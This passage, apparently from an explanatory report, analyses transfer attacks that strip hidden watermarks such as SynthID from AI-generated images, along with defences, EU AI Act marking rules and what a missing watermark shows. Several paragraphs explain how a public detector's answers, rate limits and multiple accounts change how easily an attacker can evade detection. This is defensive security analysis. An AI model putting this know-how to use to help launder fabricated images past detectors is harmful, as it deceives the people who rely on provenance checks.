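Hu and colleagues assume that the surrogates' bits are independent of one another, both on their own and once the target's bit is known. Together, these assumptions leave almost no room for the surrogates' bits to be informative about the target's, though each may sound reasonable for models trained on different samples.

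Take the bits that two surrogates decode at the same position, S₁ and S₂, and the target's bit there, T. Let Δ₁ be the probability that S₁ is 1 when T is 1, minus the probability that S₁ is 1 when T is 0. This measures how far the first surrogate's bit depends on the target's. Define Δ₂ in the same way for the second surrogate. If the two surrogates are independent once T is known, their covariance, which measures how they vary together, is

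Cov(S₁, S₂) = Δ₁ × Δ₂ × Var(T),

where Var(T) is the variance of the target's bit. If the surrogates are also independent overall, the covariance must be zero. Unless the target always returns the same bit, either Δ₁ or Δ₂ must then be zero. The same holds for every pair, so at most one surrogate can carry any information about the target's bit. Under these assumptions, the other 99 surrogates would be useless for predicting what the target does.

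The conflict also shows up in the formula for p, which applies the same two assumptions to whether bits flip. Suppose each surrogate's bit flips 80% of the time, and the target's bit flips 60% of the time when a given surrogate's does and 10% of the time when it doesn't. The target's bit then flips 50% of the time overall. The formula multiplies that 50% by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, for each surrogate whose bit flips. With four such surrogates, it gives 0.5 × 1.2⁴, or about 1.04, which is impossible for a probability. Hu and colleagues cap p at 1, so the impossible values don't appear, but the conflict remains.

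The contradiction would disappear without the assumption that the surrogates are independent overall. In the same example, Bayes' rule then gives a probability of about 0.84 that the target's bit flips, and several surrogates can be informative together. Dropping the assumption also fits the idea behind the attack better, since the models' responses to a perturbation should be correlated if it works because they share features.

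A repaired formula would still need measurements from the target, so an attacker could not use it to predict whether a perturbation will transfer. The flaw does not affect the measured evasion rates, which Hu and colleagues obtained by running the attack. Wu and Chandrasekaran reproduced the central rate without using the theorem.

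## What the dispute means for watermarks in use

Neither team attacked SynthID, Google's hidden watermark, so neither the Duke evasion rates nor the Illinois failures against other methods show how well it would resist such attacks. Far more images carry SynthID than HiDDeN or StegaStamp. By October 2026 Google had put it on more than 180 billion images and videos, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*. OpenAI adopted it in May 2026, and Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao use it too. Google DeepMind, in *Google SynthID*, names Apple as the next partner.

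SynthID shares HiDDeN's basic design but detects watermarks differently. The detectors in both papers count matching bits, whereas Gowal and colleagues designed SynthID's decoder to produce one score for whether a watermark is present and to read the hidden message separately. The version for outside partners, SynthID-O, hides 136 bits in images 512 pixels wide. A perturbation that flips bits in 30-bit HiDDeN surrogates might not change SynthID's detection score. If resemblance between surrogate and target matters as much as the Illinois results suggest, attacks built on HiDDeN surrogates would probably do badly against SynthID, but nobody has published the test.

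Google's own robustness figure for SynthID-O covers ordinary edits, such as compression, rotation and photo filters. None of them was computed to defeat a decoder, so the figure doesn't show how well the watermark resists a transfer attack. With the threshold set to flag 1 unmarked image in 1,000, SynthID-O detected 99.72% of marked images after 30 such edits, each at its most severe setting. The next best of the methods compared reached 83.37%. The EBU, an alliance of public broadcasters, notes that internet users have built tools that they claim remove SynthID, but those claims don't show how often the tools succeed.

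### What a public detector gives away

Google's SynthID detector was private when the two papers appeared. On 7 October 2026, Kohli announced a website where anyone can check a file (*We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, 2026). The no-box setting no longer applies to SynthID, because an attacker can now test whether an altered image still sets off the detector.

Jiang and colleagues needed only dozens of such answers to evade the watermarks they attacked, so the risk to a watermark in use depends heavily on how many answers one person can get. Google limits signed-in users of the Gemini app to about 10 image checks in any 24 hours, according to its page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*. An attack that needed 50 answers would take about five days for one image on one account. The new website also has daily limits. Its terms ban bulk checking by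 software, and it keeps a record of each upload for 24 hours, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*. That record could in principle help Google notice someone repeatedly submitting one picture with slight changes.

These limits fit the aim that Gowal and colleagues set out a year before the public opening. They regarded perfect security as impossible and wanted to make black-box attacks too resource-intensive to run at scale. That aim is sensible against someone who wants to remove watermarks from thousands of images, but it offers less protection against someone who has several accounts, or who has a single fabricated photograph and a week to work on it.

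For an image, the website reports only whether it found a watermark. A numerical score would help an attacker much more, because it would show which small changes brought the image closer to evading detection. The test version described in Google's May 2025 *SynthID Detector* announcement also showed where in an image a watermark was most likely. Leaving that out gives both honest users and attackers less information.

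Even a single answer from the detector helps someone using a transfer attack. A low evasion rate deters an attacker who can't check the result, but it is much less reassuring for a public detector, which lets the attacker check. Suppose one altered image in five escapes, about the highest rate that Wu and Chandrasekaran saw against methods unlike the surrogates. An attacker who can check each image and doesn't mind which one gets through will need about five checks on average.

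If the detector were kept private, hardly anyone could check for the watermark, so it would do little for the public. Gowal and colleagues also expect social networks and search engines to run decoders on most of the content people share, so attackers could learn from those sites' decisions even if the detector itself were private.

Sharing the encoder carries a separate risk. A company that marks images through an outside service can have both the original and marked copies of an image, and Gowal and colleagues say such pairs make attacks significantly easier. They also warn that publishing one model from a family could help attackers build surrogates for the private models in that family. This may matter because, in the Illinois experiments, a single closely matched surrogate was often as effective as 50.

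### Training against stronger attacks

The obvious defence is adversarial training, which adds computed perturbations to the noise layer so that the encoder and decoder learn to withstand them. It helps against attackers with limited information and computing power. Gowal and colleagues say SynthID's training may include it, but they describe the worst-case version of the problem as largely unsolved. Protecting against many kinds of attack at once either makes detection less reliable or requires a more visible watermark.

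StegaStamp illustrates both difficulties. In Google's comparison, it detected every marked image after added noise or a loss of quality, but only about 25% after spatial edits such as rotations. Its training had prepared it much better for some kinds of damage than for others. It also left visible flaws in more images than any other method tested, which a company selling an image generator is unlikely to accept.

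A provider can't easily repair a weak watermark after release. It can update the decoder when a new attack appears, but it can't change the marks in images already circulating. If the weakness is in the encoder, a better version protects only future images, and the provider has to keep detecting the old watermark as well as the new one.

### A guarantee that covers only small changes

Smoothing is the only defence here with a proof. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2024) developed it for watermarks in *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark*. Adding noise to copies of the image evens out the detector's response, which limits how much a small change to the image can move the copies' median bitwise accuracy.

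The guarantee depends on the total size of the change, R, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. Before the attack, sort the noisy copies of the marked image by bitwise accuracy, from lowest to highest. After any change of size R, the median cannot fall below the accuracy found at the fraction

Φ(−R/σ)

of the way up that list, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the accuracy at that point is above the threshold τ, no change of size R or less can evade detection.

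With an illustrative σ of 0.1, where 1 is the full range of a pixel value, about 84% of the noisy copies must decode with an accuracy above τ to guarantee detection against changes of size 0.1. For changes of size 0.3, the share rises to 99.87%. In practice the detector estimates these shares from a limited number of copies, so it can't certify detection against changes much larger than 0.3.

A change of size 0.3 is tiny for a whole picture. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 pixel values, and changing just twelve of them by 0.09 gives a total of 0.31. Against the easiest target in the Duke table, the attack's largest change to a pixel value averaged 0.09, and it can alter all 49,152 values, so it falls well outside any guarantee of this size. A smoothed detector may still catch the image, but the proof does not cover it, and Hu and colleagues evaded both smoothed detectors more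 than 77% of the time.

More noise would widen the guarantee, but the decoder must still read the bits through it, which requires a stronger and more visible watermark. Smoothing is also slow, because a detector that decodes 1,000 noisy copies does 1,000 times the work, and Gowal and colleagues expect detection to run far more often than marking.

### Keeping the method secret

Hu and colleagues recommend that providers develop new watermarking mechanisms and keep them confidential. This is probably the best defence, because the attack depends so much on surrogates resembling the target. But one leak or a good guess would defeat it, and the provider can't withdraw images it has already marked. Cryptographers usually prefer systems that stay secure when everything except a key is public.

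Secrecy also makes a watermark less useful. If every company kept its own secret method, someone with a suspicious picture would have to consult every company. Google and its partners have instead chosen a shared watermark and a public checker, which is more convenient but makes one successful attack much more useful to an attacker. SynthID is still partly secret. Google has outlined its design but not released the full system, and outsiders can see the detector's answers but not the decoder.

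The transfer attack is also only one of many attacks on watermarks, and Gowal and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of such attacks by Zhao and colleagues.

### Records that do not depend on the pixels

Content Credentials, a standard from an industry coalition called C2PA, provide evidence of an image's origin that doesn't depend on a hidden pattern surviving. They attach a record of the image's history to the file. The company that made or edited the image signs this record cryptographically, so a checker can tell if someone has altered it without a proper update. The Gemini app and OpenAI's checking page both read these records as well as SynthID watermarks. A valid signature is good evidence of where a file came from, but a missing one is very little evidence either way, because taking a screenshot discards the record.

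A provider can also keep a record of the images it generates. Gowal and colleagues explored storing a compact numerical summary of each image, called a fingerprint, and searching for close matches later. This could complement a watermark well, because the Duke attack tries to leave the image looking the same, so the altered image may still match its fingerprint. But neural networks compute these fingerprints too, so an attacker might learn to disrupt them.

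Fingerprints become harder to use as the collection grows. Storage costs rise, and so does the chance that an unrelated image resembles something in the database, so a provider may have to delete old entries. With 180 billion items already marked, this is a serious constraint. Fingerprint searches tend to produce false matches, while damaged watermarks tend to produce misses. A provider can guard against forged watermarks by requiring both signals before it accepts an image as its own. To catch images whose watermark someone has removed, it would have to accept either signal alone, which would allow more false matches.

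### What European law requires

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act now requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format that discloses its artificial origin. Systems that reached the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply from that day, and older ones had until 2 December 2026 (the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). Amendments that took effect on 27 July gave older systems the extra time (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Breaches can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *AI Act update*, a summary from FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation.

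The Act's 2024 wording requires the marking to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Providers may take into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The Act doesn't further define "robust", set a minimum detection rate or specify which attacks a watermark must survive.

That leaves room for argument about a watermark that withstands everyday edits but not a computed attack. Researchers have not found a way to make watermarks secure against a determined attacker, so a regulator would have trouble demanding such security as technically feasible. Resistance to compression and cropping is much easier to demand, because existing systems achieve it. The requirement that markings be interoperable is also in tension with the advice to keep new methods confidential. The Act's preamble mentions metadata, fingerprints and logging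 alongside watermarks, and allows providers to combine them.

A code of practice is meant to make the duty more concrete. The European Commission published the final version on 10 June and described it as voluntary (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Companies that sign the code can use it to demonstrate compliance, but only once the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have approved it as adequate. The Commission also planned guidelines on how machine-readable marking should work and whether providers could prove compliance in other ways.

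### What a missing watermark shows

A detected watermark is fairly strong evidence that a participating company's AI made or edited the image, but it doesn't show which of the two the AI did. False alarms are rare, and forgery is possible but takes effort. The absence of a watermark is much harder to interpret, and Google's guidance on it is inconsistent. On its help page for the Gemini app, Google says that if no SynthID watermark is found, Google's AI did not create or edit the image, but further down the page it says that a watermark may go undetected after many alterations. The new website is more careful and, according to Rijo, includes a warning that a negative result does not entirely rule out AI.

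Suppose a collection holds 1,000 images, 500 of them AI-made, and that the generators watermarked 60% of the AI-made images and the detector raises no false alarms. The collection then contains 300 watermarked images, 200 unmarked AI images and 500 genuine ones.

If every mark survives, the detector finds no mark in 700 images, of which 200, or 29%, are AI-made. A negative result therefore lowers the chance that an image is AI-made from 50% to 29%. If only one mark in ten survives, the detector finds 30 marks and misses 270. It then finds no mark in 970 images, of which 470, or 48%, are AI-made, so a negative result lowers the chance only from 50% to 48%.

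In general, if p is the share of images that are AI-made, c the share of those that carry a mark (the coverage) and s the share of marks that survive, then the AI-made share of images with no detected mark is

p(1 − cs) / (1 − pcs).

The result depends on coverage and survival only through their product, cs. Marking 60% of AI images and losing no watermarks to attacks gives the same 29% as marking all of them and losing 40% of the watermarks. The table uses the same collection, half of which is AI-made.

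| AI images marked | Marks that survive | AI-made share where no mark is found |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 29% |
| 60% | 10% | 48% |
| 95% | 100% | 5% |
| 95% | 10% | 48% |

Watermarking a larger share of AI images does little to help users unless the watermarks survive attacks, in which case it helps a great deal. Even with an unbreakable watermark, an image without one would still have a 29% chance of being AI-generated if half of all images were AI-generated and two in five of those were never watermarked.

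A detector can miss an AI-generated image even when no one has attacked the watermark, because the image may come from a company that uses another watermark or from a model that predates marking. Coverage also depends on the checker. The Gemini app recognises only SynthID marks from Google's own tools, so it can return a negative result for an OpenAI image that carries SynthID. Marks can also disappear without an attack. In July 2026 Reuters found that Meta's checker missed Meta's own AI images after cropping, as Constantin reports.

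The example also assumes that every image's watermark has the same chance of surviving. But people who want to deceive choose which images to attack, or use a generator that never marked them. Most AI images are harmless and nobody bothers to remove their watermarks, so the average survival rate could be high while the rate among deceptive images is low. If someone had a strong motive to fake a picture, a missing watermark is weaker evidence that the picture is not AI-generated than the average rate suggests.
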